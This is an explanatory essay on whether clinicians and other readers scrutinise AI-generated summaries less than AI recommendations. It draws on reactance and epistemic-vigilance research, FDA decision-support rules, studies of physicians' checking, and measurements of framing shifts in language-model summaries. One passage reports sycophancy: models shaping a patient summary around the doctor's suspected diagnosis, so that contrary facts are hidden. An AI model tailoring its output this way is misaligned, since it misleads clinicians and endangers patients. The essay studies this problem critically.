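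Summaries also escape scrutiny because their omissions are harder to notice than a wrong recommendation, which is visible on the screen. The prose summary left out the rise in the girl's pulse. Her doctor would have to open the record to discover this, and nothing in the summary suggests a need to check.

This follows from logic and needs no experiment, but how much it matters in practice depends on what readers expect to see. A surgeon who always wants a scan after a blow to the abdomen may notice that the summary doesn't mention one. She is less likely to notice the missing trend, because a single pulse reading looks complete. The trauma experiment could not measure how often doctors miss such omissions, because its participants heard the findings aloud and never depended on the display alone.

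Advice can also provoke resistance. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, showed this with students choosing among four granola bar recipes. Recipe C tasted better and had fewer calories than recipe B. In the first experiment, 130 students saw these ratings and then read a strong recommendation for or against one of the two recipes, either from *Health and Fitness* magazine or from a shopper at a taste test in a mall. 71% of students chose C when the magazine recommended it, and 93% chose it when the magazine recommended against it. The shopper's opinion made no significant difference. Each of the eight groups had only about 16 students, but two further experiments found similar resistance.

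Fitzsimons and Lehmann attribute this to reactance, the psychologist Jack Brehm's term for the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat. If that is the cause, people should resist less when they have no real freedom to lose. In the second experiment, all the recommendations came from the magazine. Among students who read its advice against C, 95% chose C if they had been told they might receive the bar they picked, compared with 44% if they expected a random bar. The third experiment used a questionnaire to identify students who dislike being told what to do. After the same advice, 79% of them chose C, compared with 36% of the others. Many of those others therefore seem to have taken the advice.

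A summary does not tell readers what to do, so it should not threaten their freedom and should meet less resistance than a recommendation. This is an inference, because Fitzsimons and Lehmann did not test summaries. They tested advice from people and magazines, with only a snack at stake. An online experiment with 955 people in *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) strongly supported the theory's account of how reactance arises, but it too concerned advice from one person to another.

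Reactance is also a poor substitute for scrutiny. A student who picks C because a magazine warned against it has not checked whether the warning was sound. A doctor who reacted to "Give blood" the same way would reject the advice whether it was right or wrong. Reactance doesn't fit Adam and colleagues' crisis hotline experiment very well either, because people there followed recommendations more readily than descriptive flags.

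Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people trust each other not to collide only because everyone keeps a low-level watch and becomes more alert when somebody behaves oddly. In conversation, people can direct their vigilance at the source, by asking whether the speaker is competent and honest, or at the content, by asking whether the claim is sound.

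Sperber and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Paul Grice's contrast between telling and showing. If someone tells you he has a seashell in his pocket, you have to take his word for it, but if he shows you the seashell, you can see it for yourself. Sperber and colleagues treat telling and showing as ends of a continuum, because someone who presents a logical argument does both.

When software recommends "Give blood", it is clearly telling, while a table of vital signs feels much closer to showing because the numbers look like the evidence itself. A doctor may therefore check whether each number is plausible without wondering who chose the numbers. She is still relying on the software, which selected the readings she sees. This could explain why a resident who distrusted the AI's advice called its summary objective. But Sperber and colleagues were surveying research on communication between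 people, and the trauma experiment didn't test the idea.

The research they survey also doesn't settle how readily people accept plain statements. Daniel Gilbert's team taught people supposed definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them which were false. People the researchers distracted at that moment tended to remember false sentences as true, as if belief came first and doubt took extra effort. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the test with statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and automatic acceptance disappeared. A child's vital signs matter a great deal to her doctor, so the second result seems the better guide. But both experiments used statements that were simply true or false, so they don't show how people handle a true statement that omits something.

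The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questioned the theory's basic tenets. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) defended the view that speakers are honest largely because listeners are on their guard. If vigilance developed mainly to catch dishonest people, as Sperber and colleagues suggest, people may not be very vigilant towards hospital software, which has no obvious motive to deceive whether it gives a recommendation or a summary.

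The last explanation is legal. While designing the displays, Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed physicians who worried about overriding a recommendation that the hospital had stored in the patient's record, where a lawyer might find it. Participants in the experiment had similar fears, and some thought going against the AI could cause distrust within the team. A summary contains no advice that a physician could override, so it leaves no record of disagreement.

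Nobody has tested whether this makes doctors scrutinise recommendations more. A doctor who expects to justify an override might study the recommendation closely, or she might follow it because that seems safer, which would increase over-reliance. Doctors are also liable for decisions they base on a summary, so if they worry less about summaries for legal reasons, they may be misjudging their liability.

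### Accurate summaries that steer care

The trauma display had a fixed layout, so two doctors with the same patient would have seen the same fields. Language models lack even that consistency. Goodman, Yi and Morgan (2024), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy*, a two-page opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA*, argue that a summary can be accurate and still change a patient's care. Many summaries of one record can be true, and no single way of choosing and ordering the facts is correct. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024), a news report on the article, quotes their warning that a summary's "length, organization, and tone could all nudge clinician interpretations", whether or not anyone intends it.

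EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes a demonstration in which ChatGPT-4 summarised a small sample of anonymised clinical documents. When the same prompt was run repeatedly on the same discharge documents, the summaries differed in which conditions they listed and which parts of the patient's history they emphasised. A doctor would normally see only one version and couldn't tell what another would have included or emphasised.

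The summaries also changed with the doctor's suspicions. Goodman and colleagues asked for two summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions, mentioning a concern about a heart attack in one request and pneumonia in the other, and the results differed in clinically meaningful ways. They connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to fit their answers to what the user seems to expect. Some tailoring may be useful, since a doctor worried about pneumonia does want to read about the patient's lungs. But a summary shaped around the doctor's first guess is less likely to show her the facts that count against it. That weakens the safeguard that seemed to work in the trauma experiment, where people stopped to think because the software disagreed with them.

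In another of their examples, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the summary wrongly added "fever". Together the three symptoms suggest pneumonia, so the extra word could lead a doctor to a diagnosis she would not otherwise have made. She would find the mistake if she opened the report, but fever fits the other symptoms so well that she might never think to look.

These examples show that the text varies, but not that the variation changes treatment, because no clinician made a decision from the summaries. Goodman and colleagues relied on earlier research into how framing affects clinical decisions, and called for clinical studies of the summaries themselves.

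Doctors' ratings of summaries don't show what the next doctor would do after reading them. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a language model had written them. They rated the two kinds about equally overall, although the model's summaries were less comprehensive and more likely to contain errors. A summary can therefore receive a good overall rating even when it is missing information.

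Goodman and colleagues asked for standards that go beyond accuracy, including stress tests for sycophancy and for small errors with clinical consequences. They also wanted developers to test summarising models in clinical studies before wide release, and the FDA to clarify when such a model counts as a medical device.

### How US rules treat recommendations and summaries

The last request arose from the FDA's 2022 guidance, then in force. Goodman and colleagues thought it gave developers an unintentional "roadmap" for avoiding regulation, because a language model that summarises a record produces general text, not a specific prediction about disease. The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the new version as final.

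Both versions interpret the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must be meant for displaying or analysing medical information. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the other two conditions, which concern recommendations. The software must be intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and it must allow her to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

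The final condition writes a form of scrutiny into the law, but it covers only "the basis for the recommendations". For "Give blood", that would mean letting the doctor see the findings and reasoning behind the advice. The condition does not mention the facts that a summary leaves out, which the girl's doctor would need to question the prose version.

The FDA's 2026 guidance is more relaxed about recommendations than its predecessor. According to the CITI Program, a US provider of research and compliance training, the FDA's view is that exempt software may inform or influence a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it. A list of treatment options usually fits this description. Covington notes that the FDA still interprets the law on single recommendations as it did before, and has only extended its discretion not to enforce the rules against them. The discretion applies when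 just one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase the FDA has not defined.

Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the condition that, when software drafts a radiology summary with a diagnosis, a professional should review, revise and finalise the draft. This safeguard depends on the professional reading carefully. If Mastrianni and colleagues are right, the professional may examine the diagnosis closely but pass over the summary above it.

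Goodman and colleagues had wanted the FDA to state that some requests, such as one to summarise the history relevant to a patient's risk of heart failure, make a language model function as a medical device even though it is nominally only summarising. The new guidance does not directly address this. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that it never specifically mentions artificial intelligence and that the FDA issued it without asking for public comment.

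JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* includes time-critical use among the features that can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight. A trauma-room display for the injured girl's team could therefore face regulation whether it recommended giving her blood or only listed her pulse and blood pressure.

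## Whether people check summaries less, or only check what is easy to check

The trauma doctors may have questioned recommendations but accepted summaries because summaries were harder to check. A doctor can compare "Give blood" with her own plan in a second, but to check a summary she has to open the record. If people check whatever is quick to check, and check more when a mistake would be serious, they will often scrutinise recommendations more than summaries. But they would scrutinise a summary just as much if it were equally easy to check, and would accept a recommendation without checking it if checking were hard.

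If doctors check summaries less because they see them as neutral, a hospital may need to change how doctors think about summaries. But if checking is too slow, warning doctors about summaries will do little until the hospital makes checking faster.

### Checking as a cost

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues take the second view in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They argue that people choose strategically, often without being aware of it, whether to do the task themselves, verify the AI's answer or accept it unchecked, weighing the effort of each option against what they stand to gain. Earlier experiments had found that people often accept wrong AI answers even when the AI explains itself, which some researchers attributed instead to biases that people can't easily avoid.

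On this account, many explanations failed because reading them was as much work as doing the task. Suppose an AI estimates the calories in a photograph of a meal and lists an estimate for each ingredient. Checking the list takes about as much effort as estimating the calories from scratch, so people may not check it.

A simple inequality, which is a simplification and not taken from their paper, captures the idea. A person checks an output when

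$$p \times d \times L > C$$

Here $p$ is how likely the output seems to be wrong, $d$ is the chance that checking would reveal the error, $L$ is the loss from acting on it, and $C$ is the time and effort checking takes. Suppose a doctor thinks one summary in 20 contains a serious error, expects a look at the record to reveal it half the time, and considers acting on it as bad as losing 200 minutes of her time. Checking is then worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 200 = 5 minutes to her, so she will open the record if that takes two minutes but not if it takes ten. When a child may be bleeding, the loss from acting on an error is far greater, but each minute she spends reading also does far more harm.

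Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people in five experiments with mazes. Participants had to work out which of four exits they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Checking the highlighted route was much less work than searching a large maze.

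In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of three sizes, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50. Highlighting the route made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, but made little difference in the small and medium ones. This broadly fits the account, because the highlighting saved the most effort where the task was hardest. However, the researchers had also predicted a benefit in the medium mazes, which they did not find.

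Later experiments varied the effort needed to use the explanation and the payment for correct answers. Some participants got the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", which are harder to follow than a highlighted line. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to use. It also fell when the payment was higher, which corresponds to a larger $L$ in the inequality.

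These participants earned about $4 for 20 minutes of solving puzzles, so the effects may not be the same size in a hospital. Errors in the mazes were also unusually visible, unlike omissions in a summary, because anyone who followed the line would see it cross a wall.

### What makes an answer verifiable

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. For someone making a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached that answer.

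They illustrate this with two answers that an AI supports by highlighting text. In the first, the AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so. Reading that sentence is enough to verify the answer. In the second, the AI says a film review is positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible, so someone who checked only the highlighted words would not notice that the answer is wrong.

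The film review closely resembles a misleading summary, because each excerpt is accurate but the overall impression is false. A doctor could click on every fact in the girl's prose summary, find each one in the record, and still not learn that her pulse was rising.

To support their claim, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies. They recorded whether each explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and whether people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. All five results with explanations that allowed verification showed complementary performance. Of the other 24 results, 21 did not. The remaining three did, but people in those studies performed as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

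The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were public, and one of the five is the maze study. Many of the 24 tasks also involved predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, which nobody could have verified at the time.

Even in a maze, checking the AI's route can prove that the exit is reachable, if the route is unbroken, but it can't prove that the exit is unreachable. If the route crosses a wall, the AI made a mistake, but there may be another way through.

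Fok and Weld were writing about recommendations, but summaries have a similar asymmetry. The girl's doctor can check "Pulse 138" by finding one reading. She would have to read the whole record to check that the summary omits nothing important, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her. A recommendation based on incomplete information has the same problem, since "Give blood" doesn't show whether the scan was missing from the software's input.

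Fok and Weld also question whether accepting an AI's answer without checking is always a mistake. Suppose an AI gives a lender the same advice about two loan applicants with identical files, and one repays the loan while the other defaults. By the usual definition of over-reliance, the lender was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, although nothing distinguished the two beforehand.

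Some researchers prefer to judge people's strategy, by asking whether they relied on the AI when it could be expected to do better than they would. By this standard, a doctor who seldom checks summaries against the record may be acting sensibly if the summaries are very accurate. To show that the doctor checks too little, researchers would need to know how often the summaries are wrong, how serious the errors are and how many the doctor would catch by looking.

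### How physicians check recommendations

In one experiment, 38 intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while they each treated six patients with sepsis in a simulated intensive care unit at Imperial College. For each patient, they could study a chart, a handover note and a monitor, and examine a mannequin. They prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the AI's recommended doses and could change their own. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made two of each physician's six unsafe, with doses far too high or too low.

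The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, compared with 29% of the safe ones. They would have either stopped the recommendation or asked for a senior colleague's opinion in 92% of the unsafe cases. They also looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, averaging 960 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot), compared with 700 when it was safe.

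However, physicians did not look significantly more at the patient, the monitor, the chart or the AI's explanation when the advice was unsafe. The researchers saw little sign that the physicians were trying to work out why the advice was wrong.

One possible explanation is the effort that checking takes. The physicians had just assessed the patient and chosen a dose, so they could spot an extreme recommendation by comparing two numbers. Going back to the chart would have taken more effort and told them little they didn't know. But they may also have lacked interest in the AI's reasoning, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also included no subtle errors that would have required a second look at the chart. The high rejection rate therefore shows that physicians can catch glaring errors, but it doesn't show whether they investigate recommendations that are only doubtful.

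Physicians wanted a senior or second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing the AI's advice, and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice. Asking for help was especially easy in this study because they only had to say that they wanted it, whereas on a busy ward at night they might have to wake someone up.

The second experiment, reported in *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), involved 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals. Each read 12 vignettes about patients receiving antibiotics through a drip and decided whether to switch them to oral antibiotics. For some vignettes, the clinicians had an AI's advice as well as the usual information, and could view explanations of the advice. They used the explanations only 9% of the time, but were able to identify and ignore incorrect advice.

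This again suggests that clinicians test recommendations mainly against their own judgement. They were experienced prescribers with the case in front of them, so an explanation may have added little. Where the advice did make a statistical difference, it made clinicians less likely to switch patients off a drip, with an odds ratio of 0.13 (0.03–0.50). Clinicians may feel that keeping a patient on a drip for longer is the safer mistake, and so see less need to check advice to do so, but the experiment did not test this.

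Clinicians in both studies therefore noticed many bad recommendations but made little use of the material provided to help them check. If a doctor relies on her own plan to judge a recommendation, she has little protection against a bad one when she has no plan. She often reads a summary before she knows enough about the patient to form one.

### How readers check summaries

The largest body of data on how people read AI summaries comes from web searches. Google often shows an AI Overview, a short generated answer with links to its sources, above the ordinary results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing data shared by 900 US adults. The data covered nearly 69,000 searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*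 (2026) gives the same click rates as The Decoder and reports that about 18% of searches produced an Overview.

| | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a click on a source cited in the Overview | 1% | Not applicable |
| Visits with a click on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |

People evidently seldom open the cited sources. It is less clear whether Google's AI Overviews stop them from clicking on other results, because nobody randomly assigned searches to have one. Google may show them mostly for questions with short answers, which people would not have read much about anyway. Clicking is also an imperfect measure of scrutiny, since most people click on a search result to read it, not to check something they read elsewhere.

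Low click rates could mean that people trust summaries because the summaries look neutral, or that they see no point in spending a minute to verify the year a film came out. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often the same people check an AI recommendation when the stakes and effort are similar.

Clinicians who review AI-drafted text have more reason to be careful, because they are responsible for what they send or sign. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In pilots at clinics, clinicians made little use of the drafts and almost always needed to edit them before sending. The edits suggest that they read the drafts, but they may have been changing the tone or cutting the length rather than correcting errors, as the drafts were generally longer than clinicians'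 own replies.

The evidence that reviewers catch errors is better for clinical notes. *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into draft notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. A clinician who has just spoken to the patient can check the draft against her memory of the conversation, but she can't do this with a summary of years of records that other people wrote.

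*For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, which makes it difficult to measure how many go unnoticed. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them for errors, including accidental omissions. A physician who overlooked an omission could not have reported it. To measure the proportion missed, researchers need to introduce omissions themselves or compare each note with a recording of the visit.

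*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* comes closest to the situation of a doctor reading about an unfamiliar patient. Eight physicians each answered 19 questions about the history of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients they had only the full record, and for others they also had a summary written by a language model. The summary listed its sources at the bottom by note type and date, without clickable links, so physicians had to find the notes in the record themselves. For each question, they reported whether they had consulted the record at any point.

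When they had a summary, physicians relied on it alone for 69.5% of questions. This didn't appear to make them less accurate, as they answered 88.0% of questions correctly when they used the summary and 86.4% when they relied on the record. By Fok and Weld's standard, their limited checking may have been reasonable, though a study of eight physicians could miss a small loss of accuracy.

How much they checked depended heavily on the question:

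| Topic of the question | Answered from the summary alone |
|---|---|
| Past heart procedures | 82.7% |
| Dry weight (the patient's weight without excess fluid) | 82.7% |
| Heart valve disease | 82.7% |
| Dose of diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid | 51.7% |
| Reasons not to give ACE inhibitors, a common heart drug | 27.6% |

The researchers suggest that it is easier to confirm that something is present than to trust that information missing from the summary is also missing from the record. A mention of a heart operation answers the question, but if the summary mentions no reason to avoid ACE inhibitors, there may be none or the software may have left one out. On this interpretation, physicians recognised the risk and did the extra checking.

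That suggests doctors don't simply trust summaries to be complete. But the physicians learned from the questionnaire which gap to worry about, whereas nobody asks the doctor treating the injured girl whether her pulse has changed.

Some physicians also stopped using the summaries after noticing what they believed were minor inaccuracies, which is also hard to reconcile with a general habit of treating summaries as neutral facts. In terms of the inequality, one visible mistake could raise $p$ for every other sentence in the summary. But the evidence comes from the physicians' written comments, and the researchers didn't measure how many reacted this way. Abandoning a summary is also different from scrutinising it well, since a physician may reject a mostly accurate and useful summary over a trivial slip but keep trusting one with a serious omission because they see no mistakes in it.

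### Evidence within easy reach

If the effort of checking is the main obstacle, people should read the evidence more often when it is right in front of them. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 online participants to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Each verdict came with a certainty score and two source documents, which participants could open in boxes on the same screen. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

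Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people clicked links to outside websites about 7% to 28% of the time. Easier access to the documents probably explains some of the difference. But participants in the new experiment also had a stronger reminder to check, because their whole task was deciding whether to rely on the AI.

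Another comparison in the experiment matters more for summaries, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to its groups. One group saw only the AI's verdict and certainty. The other two also saw a written explanation that quoted or described parts of the documents. One kind of explanation justified the verdict, while the other described what made the AI more or less certain.

| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
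|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |

The differences in reliance between the groups were not statistically significant.

The drop in how often people opened the evidence is the clearest sign in these studies that condensed text can lead people to check less, even when checking is no harder than before. Participants often described the explanations as useful summaries of the evidence. Yet those who opened fewer documents did not follow wrong verdicts significantly more often. The explanations quoted the sources, so some people may have found enough in them to judge the verdict. Because the explanations accompanied a verdict, the experiment doesn't show how people would treat a summary on its own.

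A study of skin conditions suggests that opening the evidence may not be enough. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes CORA, software that finds passages in medical guidelines and textbooks and uses a language model to answer questions from them. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted. They had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

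Chanda and colleagues then looked at the cases where either CORA or the physician had started with the right answer, but not both:

| | Physician thought a citation supported CORA | Physician thought no citation did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

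Physicians were far more likely to defer when they believed that a citation supported CORA's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Their belief was generally a useful guide, since CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases (84%) where they saw support in these disagreements, and following it corrected many more answers than it made wrong. But in 15 of the 23 cases where they saw support and CORA was wrong, physicians gave up a correct answer after being asked to examine the evidence.

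Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without establishing that the answer is correct. Easier access to the passages doesn't solve this, which is the same as the film review problem. In the inequality, putting the passages on the screen lowers $C$, but $d$ stays low if a passage looks convincing and doesn't reveal the error.

The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, and the 34.8% figure has a confidence interval of 17.2% to 52.6%. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. Those who already found the answer persuasive may have judged the passages more generously, so the study can't show that the citations caused the deference.

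### Giving the same error in both forms

None of these experiments showed the same error to some people as a recommendation and to others as a summary. The intensive care physicians were judging drug doses, while the Google users were reading answers to everyday questions, so they may have behaved differently because of the stakes, the effort or their expertise. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment came closer because it compared wrong descriptions with wrong commands, but it measured how well the pilots handled the ice, not whether they checked the display.

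A direct test could use the injured girl's record. Suppose the software mistakenly uses another patient's pulse of 92 instead of hers, which is 138. Some doctors see the recommendation "Do not give blood", and others see the summary "Pulse 92 and steady". The true reading is one click away for half of each group and four screens away for the other half, and the software logs who opens it. If people check summaries less because of their form, doctors who see the summary will open the reading less often than those who see the recommendation, whether it is one click or four screens away. If only the effort of checking matters, the two groups will check equally often when the reading is equally easy to reach, and both will check less when it is four screens away.

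The checks would not be equally hard even if they took the same number of clicks. A doctor can verify the pulse by reading one number, but to verify the recommendation she has to find that number and weigh it against everything else she knows. The researchers could give both groups the same fact to verify by wording the recommendation as "Do not give blood: pulse 92 and steady", but they would then be measuring the effect of adding an instruction to a summary.

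Researchers could also ask half the doctors to write down a plan before seeing the AI's recommendation or summary. If only those doctors scrutinise recommendations more than summaries, the likely reason is that they compare the recommendation with their plan. Some of the outputs would need to be correct, because otherwise a doctor who rejected everything would look vigilant.

Omissions would need a separate test, in which the software leaves out the rise in the girl's pulse, so neither output reflects it. Chanda and colleagues call for experiments that vary the correctness of an answer separately from the quality of its citations. The cited passages would support the answer, only match its topic, or contradict it. Adding these variations to the test would show whether doctors who open the source can recognise that it contradicts what they have just read.

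## How AI summaries change the emphasis of their sources

Researchers can learn a lot about misleading summaries without involving readers, by comparing each summary with its source. Many such comparisons test only for false statements. A summary that passes can still mislead through selective emphasis, the choice of what to include, what to put first and how strongly to word it.

### Misleading with true statements

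The injured girl's record can illustrate the main ways AI summaries change the emphasis of their sources. Suppose the ambulance crew also wrote "no bruising seen, clothing not removed".

| Route | In the record | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Pulse 138 and rising | "Pulse 138" |
| Order | A blow to the abdomen, pain, a fast pulse; awake and talking | "Awake and talking" comes first and the pain comes last |
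| Strength of wording | Abdominal pain | "Some abdominal discomfort" |
| Dropped qualification | No bruising seen, clothing not removed | "No bruising seen" |
| A prompt that signals the answer wanted | The whole record | Asked why she can safely wait, the software lists her alertness and normal blood pressure |

Every statement in the right-hand column is true. Dropping a qualification is a kind of omission, but it does extra damage because the claim it limited remains and now looks stronger than the evidence behind it. The prompt changes the emphasis through the other four routes, by affecting which facts the software selects and how it words them.

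Goodman and colleagues' paired requests, one mentioning a heart attack and the other pneumonia, are an example of the prompt route, but they don't show how often it occurs. Researchers have measured some of the other routes, mostly using product reviews, news and scientific papers.

### Changes in tone and position

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured tone and position separately. They had four language models summarise 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN.

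To measure tone, they used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to class each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The framing-change fraction is the share of summaries whose class differs from the source's:

$$\text{framing-change fraction} = \frac{\text{summaries whose class differs from the source's}}{\text{all summaries}}$$

If 160 of 1,000 summaries change class, the fraction is 16%, which is the figure for GPT-3.5-turbo on the Amazon reviews.

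To measure position, they split each source into three equal parts and calculated how closely the summary resembled each part. They used a model that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They then compared the lists using cosine similarity, where 1 is the closest match. The primacy score is the share of summaries whose similarity to the beginning exceeds their similarity to the middle by more than 0.05. For example, a summary that scores 0.85 for the beginning and 0.82 for the middle does not count towards it, because the difference is only 0.03.

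| Model | Framing changed, reviews | Framing changed, interviews | Primacy, reviews | Primacy, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |

Alessa and colleagues report averages of 21.86% for framing changes and 5.94% for primacy. Both are simple averages of the eight model-and-dataset pairs in the table. Without Phi-3-mini, a small model, the framing average would be about 19%.

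Most of the changes were modest, and switches between positive and negative made up no more than 4% of summaries for any model on either dataset. In the interviews, the models turned negative sources into neutral summaries (8.9% to 13.1%) somewhat more often than they turned neutral sources into negative ones (7.3% to 8.6%). In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. The models therefore tended to make the tone more neutral. If they did the same to medical records, which this study did not cover, doctors would be more likely to get summaries that were too calm than too alarming.

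A change of class is not always a distortion, as one of the paper's examples suggests. A customer praised a tablet's apps and custom home pages, complained about its storage and battery, and ended by saying they were returning it. GPT-4o-mini classed this review as neutral and GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it as negative, which counts as a framing change. But the customer was returning the tablet, so "negative" is a fair description of their verdict. GPT-4o-mini will also misclassify some texts, which can create a false framing change or hide a real one.

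The measure does not detect other distortions. For example, a summary could leave out the rise in the girl's pulse and still match the overall tone of her record. The primacy score has a similar limit, because a summary that resembles the beginning of its source is flawed only if something important comes later. This is often true of hospital records, because chronological notes usually end with the newest findings.

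Alessa and colleagues also tried 18 ways of reducing these problems and found that fixing one tended to worsen another. For example, they had Llama-3-8B summarise each third of a review separately and then joined the pieces. The summaries covered the reviews better on average, but the primacy score rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. Making negative words less likely cut framing changes from 14.5% to 13.6% but raised the primacy score to 18.4%.

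All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current software. Alessa and colleagues did not test whether such changes affect readers. They assumed so from older psychology research and planned a user study to find out.

### Framing in news summaries

The tablet review shows why human summaries are useful for comparison, and Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) provide them for news in *Frame In, Frame Out*. They call a summary framed if it presents the event through an identifiable interpretation, for instance by assigning blame, using evaluative words or leaving something out. For a BBC article about a study of meat sold in South Africa, the human summary listed donkey, water buffalo and goat among the meats sold as burgers and sausages, and attributed this to a study. A model's summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that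 contain animals". It added an alarming judgement and omitted the facts a reader would need to assess it.

The benchmark contains 15,499 one-sentence summaries by 27 systems. Three language models labelled each summary as framed or not framed, and the majority decided. To check this jury, a linguistics expert labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert when unsure. Agreement between the experts and the jury was reasonable but far from perfect, with a kappa of about 0.62. (Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete.)

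Pastorino and Moosavi then corrected for the jury's errors. When the jury called a summary framed, the experts agreed 77.8% of the time. When it called a summary not framed, the experts considered it framed after all 16.3% of the time. Each summary therefore counts as 0.778 or 0.163 of a framed summary. If the jury labelled 50 of 100 summaries as framed, the corrected rate would be

$$\frac{50 \times 0.778 + 50 \times 0.163}{100} \approx 47\%$$

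After this correction, human writers framed about 31% of summaries on health and science and about 53% of those on politics. Many of the larger models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA, framed summaries more often than the human writers did on both topics. The health result is more relevant to clinical software, because people expect neutral writing about health and the human writers mostly provided it.

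Smaller models often framed less than people did, but Pastorino and Moosavi think this is partly because the models' summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Models that developers had trained further on this kind of BBC summary had framing rates about 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions. Within model families, larger versions tended to frame slightly less. Training therefore seems to matter more than size, although the researchers did not vary the two independently.

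The correction can't produce a rate below 16.3% or above 77.8%, so it shrinks the differences between systems. The experts labelled only model-written summaries, so the comparison between people and models will be inaccurate if the jury makes different mistakes on human writing. The label also records only whether the summary is framed, not whether the article was framed in the same way, so a system that faithfully condensed a slanted article would still count as framing it.

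Summarising an article in one sentence also forces a writer to choose what to emphasise. A paragraph about a patient leaves more room for balance, so these rates may not apply to clinical summaries.

### Conclusions broader than the evidence

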